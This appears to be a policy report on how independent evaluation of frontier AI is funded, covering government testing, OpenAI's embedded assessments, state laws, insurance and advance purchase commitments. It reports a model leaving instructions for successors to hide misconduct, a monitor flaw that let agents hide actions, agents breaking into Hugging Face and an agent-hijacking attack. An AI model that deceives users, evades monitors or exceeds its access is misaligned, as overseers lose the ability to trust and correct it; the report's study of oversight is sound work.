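Donors can have ties to the labs too. Jaan Tallinn, one of the best-known donors to AI safety work, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. An evaluator with several unrelated donors can survive losing one, but few sources fund outside evaluation.

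### Government testing

Governments can pay for testing without charging developers. Britain gave £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became AISI. The American institute that became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) started with up to $10 million from Congress for 2024. Both test models under voluntary agreements with developers.

Some of this work closely resembles what start-ups like Gray Swan charge for. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI's staff attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a user's behalf. They found two previously unknown security flaws and combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

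Yet free government testing has not driven out paid suppliers. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed the outside testers of its o3 model, which included the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs, a start-up now called Irregular. Investors still valued Irregular highly a year later. A lab can use several testers for the same model because each may find different flaws, and a government team can't test every release of every product.

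Free testing, like free software, probably reduces what labs will pay for some evaluations. AISI and CAISI focus on national security risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and can draw on government experts whom a start-up would struggle to hire. Routine red teaming is a safer business for start-ups because labs need it more often than a small public team can provide.

Government evaluators also need the goodwill of ministers and of the companies they test. In 2025 the UK and the US both removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names. A minister who wants AI companies to invest in the country may not welcome a harsh report about one of them, and the company can stop cooperating because its testing agreement is voluntary.

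### Pooled fees

Developers could also pay into a common fund and let someone else choose the evaluators, much as in the Gujarat experiment. An evaluator's next contract would then not depend on the lab it was testing. A contribution of 0.1% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue would raise about $105 million a year, six times METR's grant from the Audacious Project.

Keeping every lab in the fund would be difficult. A lab could leave after a bad report, and the evaluator would know this before writing it. The Frontier Model Forum's existing fund avoids this problem because it pays for research projects, not judgments of its members' safety. The factories in the Gujarat experiment could not leave after a bad report because the state required audits.

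### Why evaluators wanted to work inside the labs

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is no longer enough. A model can do serious harm while its developer is still using it internally, for example by sabotaging its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where a model runs. An outsider who can only send questions to the finished model learns very little about harm during internal use or about these procedures.

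METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to work inside OpenAI and test its internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report and told them that it had fixed all the flaws affecting the safeguards it was using, though the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

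The public learned much less. METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary. They had also agreed to let OpenAI remove sensitive information and not to disclose independently what it removed, so readers couldn't tell how much was missing.

A second investigation examined how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three outside researchers initially had two days on site, later extended to six. They had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

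Anthropic then pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. OpenAI appears to have acted first, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. Anthropic has given outsiders internal information for particular studies, including a METR report of 5 November, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

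### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessments. California had already sued the company over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI presented the assessments as part of its commitments under a White House accord.

| Assessor | What it examines | Extent of the work | What it can publish |
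|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports, after OpenAI's redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed | One large training run at first | Findings, after OpenAI's redactions |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | A report on released models only, after OpenAI's redactions |
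| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Researchers working inside OpenAI | Findings as the work progresses |

Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining human control, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. One recent reason to examine them is that OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in training, left instructions telling its future versions to hide errors and misconduct from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

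For this work, OpenAI agreed to provide relevant code, training data and records of training, and to let Apollo question unfinished versions of the models. OpenAI may withhold information that is technically hard to share, creates a security risk or contains intellectual property, but it may not withhold information for being unfavourable. Apollo's staff work on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI selects which of its employees they may talk to.

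Apollo's right to publish has a similar limit. It can't use what it learns from an employee unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this affects its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. METR and Redwood had no such right over redactions in the summer.

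METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities, examine the model at different points and read records of what it did. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR proposed in October. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not agreed on its scope.

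The payment terms are clearest for Transluce. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that neither the organisation nor its staff will accept payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. METR doesn't take fees from developers for evaluations either. Apollo and Goodfire are companies with investors, and OpenAI usually offers to pay outside testers, so they may well be earning money from the work.

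Transluce does the work for free, but OpenAI limits its access and what it can publish. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for further access. It can also ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In return, Transluce has editorial control, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give the full report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The two organisations plan a deeper assessment, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027.

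Goodfire's role is different because OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its work. They will use its findings to debug training and improve the models. The blogger thezvi thought this looked much like contract work, but he was glad OpenAI was getting help with interpretability.

### The dispute over employee-level access

Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She thought interviews were important because employees can point out what an outsider has missed. No assessor could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. thezvi pointed out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows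 its own safety practices.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also accused it of retreating from the pledge. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He argued that embedded auditing will work only if auditors get the same access as employees, rather than being hired "to do a specific job".

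OpenAI replied that the industry has no standard for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can ask the company to confirm things they hear informally. Its published protocols also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. OpenAI has some reason to be cautious, since evaluators who work inside several labs could carry secrets from one to another.

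In early December the disagreement spread to Apollo, one of the assessors. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had treated the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). One of the four broad claims Apollo is supposed to judge concerns how models behave when OpenAI's staff use them, and Apollo can't settle that claim by examining a single stage of training.

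Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access OpenAI initially planned to give. In his account, reported in Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Apollo has access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run, the transcripts, the monitors and staff, and can ask for more. Chen was disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence the decision publicly while the two sides were still talking. Neither side has identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, so it is hard to tell who is right about the limits.

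Nightingale's researchers expect Apollo to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Such a report would still be useful if it explained what was missing, but it would not show whether the models are safe.

Apollo took a commercial risk by complaining, because OpenAI is its research partner, a supplier to its monitoring business and a possible customer. The complaint shows that an evaluator with these ties can still criticise a lab, but not how often evaluators with similar ties keep quiet.

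Money seems to have been a small part of the dispute. At $500,000 a person per year, Apollo's team would cost about $1 million for the four months, which OpenAI or a donor could easily pay. The two sides are arguing about how much Apollo may see, and Transluce faces similar limits even though it accepts no fee.

### *Frontier AI Auditing*

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by former OpenAI head of policy research Miles Brundage and many colleagues, offers a way to judge such arrangements. It proposes that outsiders use non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims. It compares AI with consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains, which all get closer outside scrutiny.

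The paper sets out four levels of assurance. Level 1 is an audit of particular systems over a limited period. Levels 2 and 3 give auditors progressively more information and more ways to check what the company tells them. At level 4, auditors verify the company's claims continuously, with methods that would work even if the company tried to deceive them. The paper recommends level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 as an early goal for the most advanced ones.

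OpenAI's November agreements go further than ordinary tests of a finished model, because the assessors can also study training and internal use. The agreements still fall far short of level 4, since OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo meets and may withhold some evidence. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators without defining it. They propose a common way to describe the kinds and levels of access, so that readers could tell a deep assessment from a shallow one.

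*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes independence rules borrowed from financial auditing. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties to developers, and people would have to wait before moving between jobs at auditors and developers. These rules would make conflicts of interest easier to see, but an auditor could follow them and still depend on one lab for a fifth of its income.

Who pays would also matter more at higher levels of assurance, because donors can fund a few pilots more easily than permanent auditors at every lab. At $500,000 a person, a permanent team of ten at each of five labs would cost $25 million a year, and METR's grant from the Audacious Project would cover about eight months of that.

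### What developers can buy without spoiling it

A developer can safely pay for work when it wants that work to find problems. In red teaming, for example, a lab pays a supplier to attack its model and wants it to find as many weaknesses as possible before criminals do. A supplier that reported none would look incompetent. Debugging is similar, so Goodfire's work for OpenAI's researchers could be useful even if OpenAI paid the full cost. The flaws that METR and Redwood found when they tested OpenAI's monitoring would also have been just as real if OpenAI had paid for the test.

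The same payment is a problem when the evaluator tells the public that a model is safe. The lab then wants a favourable answer, and readers can't easily check whether the evaluator looked hard enough. A private red-teaming report can become this kind of public verdict if the lab quotes only the reassuring parts in a system card.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes grades for AI companies without being hired by them. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. OpenAI came first in risk assessment, partly because it had worked with a range of outside testers. Public grades that labs don't fund can therefore give them a reason to pay for private tests. But a grader without access to a lab's internal records can count its outside testers more easily than it can judge how much the lab let them see.

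Having one organisation sell the private tests and publish the verdicts would save money, since both jobs need much of the same software and expertise. In the bargaining example, fees from five labs left a tool $2.67 million a year short of its cost, and a donor could make up the difference in return for a public report. But the evaluator would then report on customers that supply $10 million of its $12.67 million annual income, much as Andersen audited a company that also bought its consulting. It could publish verdicts only on labs that are not its customers, but the market has only five labs, so each new customer would leave it one fewer to report on.

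Separate organisations avoid that conflict but duplicate some work. A donor or government could fund an evaluation by a team the size of Apollo's for about $1 million. The lab would still have to give the team access, which it can refuse under a voluntary agreement.

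## Demand created by law, voluntary accords, insurance and advance purchase

A lab can refuse a voluntary test, but if the law requires the test, refusing risks a fine, a lawsuit or a delay. Such a law makes testing worth more to existing frontier labs, though it doesn't increase their number. Insurers can have a similar effect by charging untested companies more. A donor or government can also create demand by promising to buy a tool before anyone has built it.

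### How a rule changes the price

In the bargaining example, five labs that each valued the tool at $4 million a year paid half that, leaving the seller $2.67 million short of its costs. Suppose a new rule requires the kind of testing the tool does, and complying is worth $2 million a year to each lab. The tool is then worth $6 million a year to each lab, the price rises to $3 million, and the seller receives $15 million from the five labs against costs of $12.67 million.

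A weaker incentive would also be enough. With an even split, the seller breaks even once each lab values the tool at $5.07 million, so the rule has to raise that value by only $1.07 million.

The calculation assumes that the lab has no cheaper way to comply. In an earlier example, a free tool provided $3 million of the original $4 million benefit. If that free tool also satisfies the rule, the paid one still adds only $1 million, so the rule doesn't increase what the lab would pay for it. The same is true if the lab's own staff can satisfy the rule at little cost.

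| Situation | What the paid tool adds for each lab | Revenue from five labs | Compared with the $12.67 million needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, no free tool | $4 million | $10 million | $2.67 million short |
| Rule that only the paid tool satisfies, no free tool | $6 million | $15 million | $2.33 million over |
| Rule that only the paid tool satisfies, free tool available | $3 million | $7.5 million | $5.17 million short |
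| Rule that the free tool also satisfies | $1 million | $2.5 million | $10.17 million short |

A weak standard has a similar effect. If an auditor who reads only the lab's paperwork can certify compliance for $300,000, each lab can get the $2 million legal benefit for that price, so the rule raises what a lab will pay for the thorough tool by only $300,000. The thorough supplier's revenue rises to $10.75 million, but it still loses money, while the cheap auditor prospers.

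Success may also attract competitors. Two suppliers with the costs in the example together need $25.33 million a year, so $15 million would not support both. A regulator that wants labs to have a choice of auditors therefore has to make testing worth considerably more, or accept suppliers with lower fixed costs.

### What the rules require

By December 2026 several laws and agreements mentioned outside testing of frontier models, but few obliged anyone to buy it.

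| Instrument | Force | What it requires of outside testing | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Independent evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators | January 2026 |
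| New York's RAISE Act | Binding | No independent audit | January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Binding | Yearly independent audit | January 2028 |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Binding on auditors only | Standards for auditors, but no duty to hire one | Phased in from 2027 to 2029 |
| White House accord | Promise | Work with an independent external auditor or evaluator | Signed September 2026 |
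| Paris Call | Promise | Help qualified independent experts evaluate models | Signed November 2026 |

The Illinois law comes closest to the rule in the example. It covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Every year, each must hire an independent auditor with technical expertise in frontier model safety, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report. The law firm Cooley (2026) compared the three states' laws and found no such duty in California or New York. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly audits from January 2026, according to the bill's summary on LegiPlex.

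The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, which largely means following its own safety plan. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, pointed out that a company could do everything in its plan and still release something risky. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) quotes him calling the law a huge step forward but wanting outsiders to judge the risks themselves. A compliance audit may need interviews and records more than a new test for deception. Much of the money could therefore stay with accountants and consultants unless they buy tools from specialists.

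The fines are also too small, by themselves, to make an expensive audit worth buying. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A lab that skipped three yearly audits would risk $7 million, slightly less than the $7.6 million it would pay for the tool in the base example over the same period. It might face further fines for failing to publish the reports, and the bad publicity would probably cost it much more than the fines.

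The law also won't add buyers quickly. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that only a handful of models exceed the threshold now, though analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Each developer needs one audit a year, however many models it has. If the same few labs train most of the 200, auditors will have more models to examine but few new customers.

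The European Union's AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by attacking them on purpose. A developer can follow the 2025 code of practice to show that it complies. The code calls for qualified outside evaluators as well as internal tests. A developer can go without outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and failed to find any. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a proper search.

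That second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce. It also gives a lab a way to avoid paying, since offering a low fee and strict confidentiality terms would make its search for an evaluator more likely to fail. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025. It must still comply with the Act, but it can propose another way to do so.

California regulates AI auditors but does not require anyone to hire them. SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, lets the state designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), they may charge the companies they assess reasonable market rates, as long as payment does not depend on the result. AB 1405 sets up a register of auditors, and from 2029 only those on it may sell audits of compliance with the state's AI laws.

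A developer's main reason to hire a designated auditor is the risk of being sued. If someone claims that an AI system harmed them, having had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Suppose a lab expects lawsuits to cost an average of $10 million a year and thinks an audit would reduce that by a tenth. The audit is worth $1 million a year to the lab, just under the $1.07 million that the seller in the example needs the rule to add.

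An early version of the bill offered much more. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that courts would have presumed that a developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. That protection could have been worth many millions to a lab, but it would also have led labs to seek out the most lenient certifiers.

On 18 September, after AI agents attacked Hugging Face, Newsom issued an executive order that brought forward the deadlines for both laws, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). The order also asked for expert recommendations by 16 November on whether frontier labs should have to host verification organisations on site. It does not itself require labs to host anyone, but a law that did would create steady demand for outside staff and probably for the tools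 they use.

### Promises by developers

Six technology executives, including the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. One of its four layers of control is an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirement, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method.

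The accord has had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when it brought four outside assessors into the company. But two of the four, Transluce and METR, don't charge for this work, so a lab can keep its promise partly with donor-funded work. This may produce good evaluations without helping a seller recover the cost of a tool.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. In it, developers promise to make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate their models, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The Next Web noted that the commitment to outside testing applies only "where appropriate", and that Google and Meta did not sign. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or sanctions in the French government's announcement.

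The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public directory. This would help researchers and customers compare models, but evaluators would find it even harder to resell those results.

American government testing is free to developers too. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let federal testers examine their models, as Anthropic and OpenAI already did. An executive order the following month called for a framework under which developers would give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) criticises the White House for keeping that framework secret. The secrecy makes it harder for outside sellers to design tools that meet the government's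 standard.

The testing centre is also too small to be a major customer. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. That entire budget would not pay for one year of the tool in the base example. The European Union's AI Office has bought some outside help. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical work on the risks of general-purpose models, in six contracts.

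### The argument over mandatory assessment

Newsom commissioned a group of academics to advise California after he vetoed SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) presents their conclusions, takes "trust but verify" as its motto and does not endorse any particular law. They argue that developers know much more about their models than anyone else and disclose too little of what they know. From the history of consumer products and energy companies, they conclude that policy should use the industry's expertise but also provide ways to check its safety claims independently.

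They recommend legal "safe harbours" to protect outside evaluators who test a model in good faith from being sued or losing access. This could bring in many more academics and volunteers, but it would not oblige labs to pay them, so it would increase the supply of testing much more than the revenue from it.

Cost is the most obvious objection to compulsory assessment. In the base example, each lab's $2.53 million share is about 0.5% of the revenue of the smallest company the Illinois law covers, and less than 0.007% of OpenAI's annualised revenue of more than $40 billion. The fee is therefore a weak reason for the largest labs to object, though staff time and delays may cost them more. Bommasani and colleagues say that thresholds should fit a rule's purpose and change with the technology. This matters most for companies just large enough to be covered.

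Several states could also each demand their own audit. Under California's SB 813, the state must, where practicable, accept earlier audits that meet substantially similar requirements. That saves labs money, but auditors can't count on selling the same work again for each state.

Another objection is that too few people can do the work. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the labs, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. If a law suddenly requires more evaluators than exist, their pay will rise. Most of the extra $5 million a year that the rule brings in the example could then go to salaries instead of repaying the cost of the tool. Higher pay might eventually draw people out of the labs, and the long delay before the Illinois audits begin gives suppliers time to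 train more evaluators.

The evaluators also lack agreed standards. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the Illinois bill would make private companies reach "highly subjective determinations" about safety without national standards or certification. Bommasani and colleagues themselves describe the science of AI evaluation as immature. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill anyway, perhaps because they expect the audit to be useful or because they expect it to be undemanding.

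Finally, the labs may control the people who assess them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that companies still run their own evaluations or choose the outside evaluators. It proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, which would also replace five price negotiations with one. The Illinois law bars auditors with certain conflicts of interest, but the lab still chooses and hires the auditor.

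### Insurance

Insurers can reward testing even where no law requires it. If tests show that a company is less likely to cause a loss, an insurer can charge it a lower premium, and the company can spend part of the saving on the tests.

Suppose a business has a 2% chance each year that its AI agent causes a $10 million loss. The average loss is $200,000 a year, and an insurer that adds 30% for costs and profit charges $260,000. If a testing and monitoring tool halves the chance of a loss, the premium falls to $130,000. The business would save money by buying the tool at any price below $130,000, which is well above the $30,000 that ordinary companies pay in the example.

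Fire insurers set a precedent in 1894, when they funded a laboratory that William Merrill set up in Chicago to test electrical products. It became Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark many buyers came to expect on electrical goods. Because the insurers paid for fire damage, they had a direct interest in honest tests.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is trying to do the same for AI agents. Its founders include Rune Kvist, an early Anthropic employee, and Rajiv Dattani, formerly of METR. AIUC announced $15 million of investment in July 2025. It publishes a standard, AIUC-1, that covers areas such as security, reliability and data handling. A company that passes an audit against the standard can get a certificate and insurance for losses its agents cause. In early 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and voice agents, announced that it had obtained this insurance.

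The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian company that began by testing AI models, started selling cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. Armilla's move into insurance suggests that customers may be more willing to pay for a test when it comes with a promise of compensation. These products show that insurers will price at least some AI risks, but announcements of new policies don't show how much money reaches the makers of testing tools.

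So far this demand comes mostly from companies that sell or use agents, so it does little for tests of extreme risks.

Insurance could raise demand from the labs too. If a lab bought $300 million of cover and had a 1% chance each year of a claim for the full amount, the premium would be $3.9 million on the same assumptions. A tool that halved that chance would save the lab $1.95 million a year, almost exactly what the rule added in the earlier calculation.

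Insurers have little experience to help them estimate how likely AI systems are to cause losses. One faulty model could also cause losses at thousands of insured companies on the same day, whereas house fires mostly happen separately. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that insurers were reluctant to give OpenAI and Anthropic enough cover for claims that could run to billions of dollars.

The premium reflects only the losses that the insurer would have to pay. If a disaster cost $100 billion and the policy paid at most $300 million, the insurer would bear 0.3% of the harm, and any premium discount for a tool that prevented the disaster would reflect only that share. A law could require labs to carry more insurance, as the United States does for nuclear power stations, but insurers would have to be willing to sell it.

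### Advance market commitments

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product, or to subsidise purchases of it, if someone develops one that meets a set standard. The economist Michael Kremer developed the idea with vaccines for diseases of poor countries in mind. Drug companies feared that once they had done the research, governments and aid agencies could push the price down to the cost of manufacturing.

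In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Manufacturers had to supply poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return they received about $3.50 extra on the early doses. Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported in 2020 that the programme had helped immunise more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives.

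Their evidence is weaker on whether such a promise can produce a new invention. Suitable vaccines were already well advanced in 2009, so the money mainly encouraged companies to build factories and sell cheaply. Nobody knows how quickly they would have done so without it. An interpretability tool that reliably detects deception is further off than those vaccines were.

In the base example, a funder could close the seller's gap by paying the seller about $533,000 a year for each lab that uses the tool. That comes to $8 million over three years, and the funder would pay nothing if no lab used it. But the contract would have to fix the price the labs pay. Otherwise each lab could bargain the price down from $2 million to $1.73 million, knowing that the seller would lose the subsidy if the deal failed. Half the subsidy would then go to the labs, and the funder would need to promise $16 million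 to close the same gap.

The promise must be even larger if the tool might not work. Suppose development costs $20 million and has a 50% chance of success, and all five labs would each pay $2 million a year to use the tool if it works. Investors then need a promise of $28 million to break even on average, because half the time they lose their whole investment.

### Writing the standard

The hardest part of an advance purchase commitment for a safety tool is specifying what the funder will buy. Vaccine makers can run a trial and count infections, but nobody can count how often frontier models secretly work against their developers, because the failures that matter most are the ones nobody has noticed.

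Monitoring is the easier case. A funder could require a monitor to catch 90% of serious failures, block fewer than one action in a thousand and add no more than 5% to the cost of running an agent. Apollo's Watcher already meets those thresholds on failures that Apollo planted itself. The funder would therefore need an independent team to plant the failures, keep them secret and try to evade the monitor. The funder would also need to specify which models the monitor must work on. If a seller spends two years on development, the monitor has to be tested on models that did not exist when the funder made the promise, and only the labs can provide those models before release.

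*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, describes an experiment that could be a starting point for interpretability. Anthropic's researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. A funder could run many such contests and pay for a tool if teams with it found the hidden goals more often than equally skilled teams without it.

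Even that would leave some doubt. The successful teams could search the training data as well as the model's internals, so their success does not by itself show that they succeeded because of interpretability. A goal that researchers plant may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident. A seller that knows how the funder plants goals could build a tool that finds those goals and little else.

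The funder must also decide what counts as use, which is harder than counting the doses delivered in a vaccine programme. If it pays whenever a lab signs a contract, the lab can take the tool and ignore it. If it demands proof that staff act on the warnings, someone needs access to the lab's internal records.

No funder is known to have made an advance market commitment for an AI safety tool, but companies have made one for carbon removal. In 2022 Alphabet, Meta, Stripe, Shopify and McKinsey pledged $925 million to buy it through a company called Frontier. AI labs could pool their own money in the same way if they could agree on a standard and avoid free-riding.

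Governments may have their own reasons to buy AI safety tools. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends that the United States speed up the development of technology that would let rival parties check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. A government that needs such tools for a treaty could specify what they must do more easily than a donor who has to guess what the labs will need.

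### Grants and prizes

A grant pays for work before anyone knows whether it will succeed. A prize pays for a success, whether or not anyone goes on to use it. With the same 50% chance of failure and $2 million a year from each lab if the tool works, the three kinds of support compare as follows:

| | Amount needed | If development fails | If the tool passes but labs don't use it |
|---|---|---|---|
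| Grant | $14 million in advance | Funder loses $14 million | Funder loses $14 million |
| Prize | $28 million on passing the test | Funder pays nothing | Funder pays $28 million |
| Advance market commitment | $28 million as labs use the tool | Funder pays nothing | Funder pays nothing |

On average, all three cost the funder $14 million. They differ in who provides the money at the start and who bears the risk. A university group or small non-profit can't spend $20 million in the hope of a prize, so a grant suits early research better. A prize or purchase commitment suits a problem that several well-funded companies could solve, when the funder doesn't know which to back. Under either, investors would have to trust the funder to pay years later, when its leadership or priorities may have changed.

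Grants are by far the most common of these for AI safety. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute and several partners opened the Alignment Project with £15 million for research and individual grants of up to £1 million. A grant of that size is enough for a team to explore an idea, but it is at most a twentieth of what it would cost to build and maintain the tool in the base example for three years.

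Prizes have mostly been smaller. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center paid out $274,000 for ideas on how to elicit the knowledge inside a model. The Center for AI Safety later offered $250,000 for new safety benchmarks through its SafeBench competition. Sums like these can reward a good proposal or pay for a modest test set, but they are too small to cover years of upkeep.

The US defence research agency DARPA offered a larger prize, totalling $29.5 million, in its AI Cyber Challenge for teams whose systems could find and repair software flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs and scored the teams on how many they found and fixed. In the final in August 2025, the systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, which suggests that the test measured a useful skill. The finalists agreed to release their systems as open source, so the prize money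 had to replace sales revenue.

Software flaws suit this kind of contest because anyone can run the program and check whether a repair works. A funder that wanted to reward a deception detector would first need a comparable way to confirm the detector's findings. It may therefore make sense to fund better tests with grants before offering a large prize for passing them.
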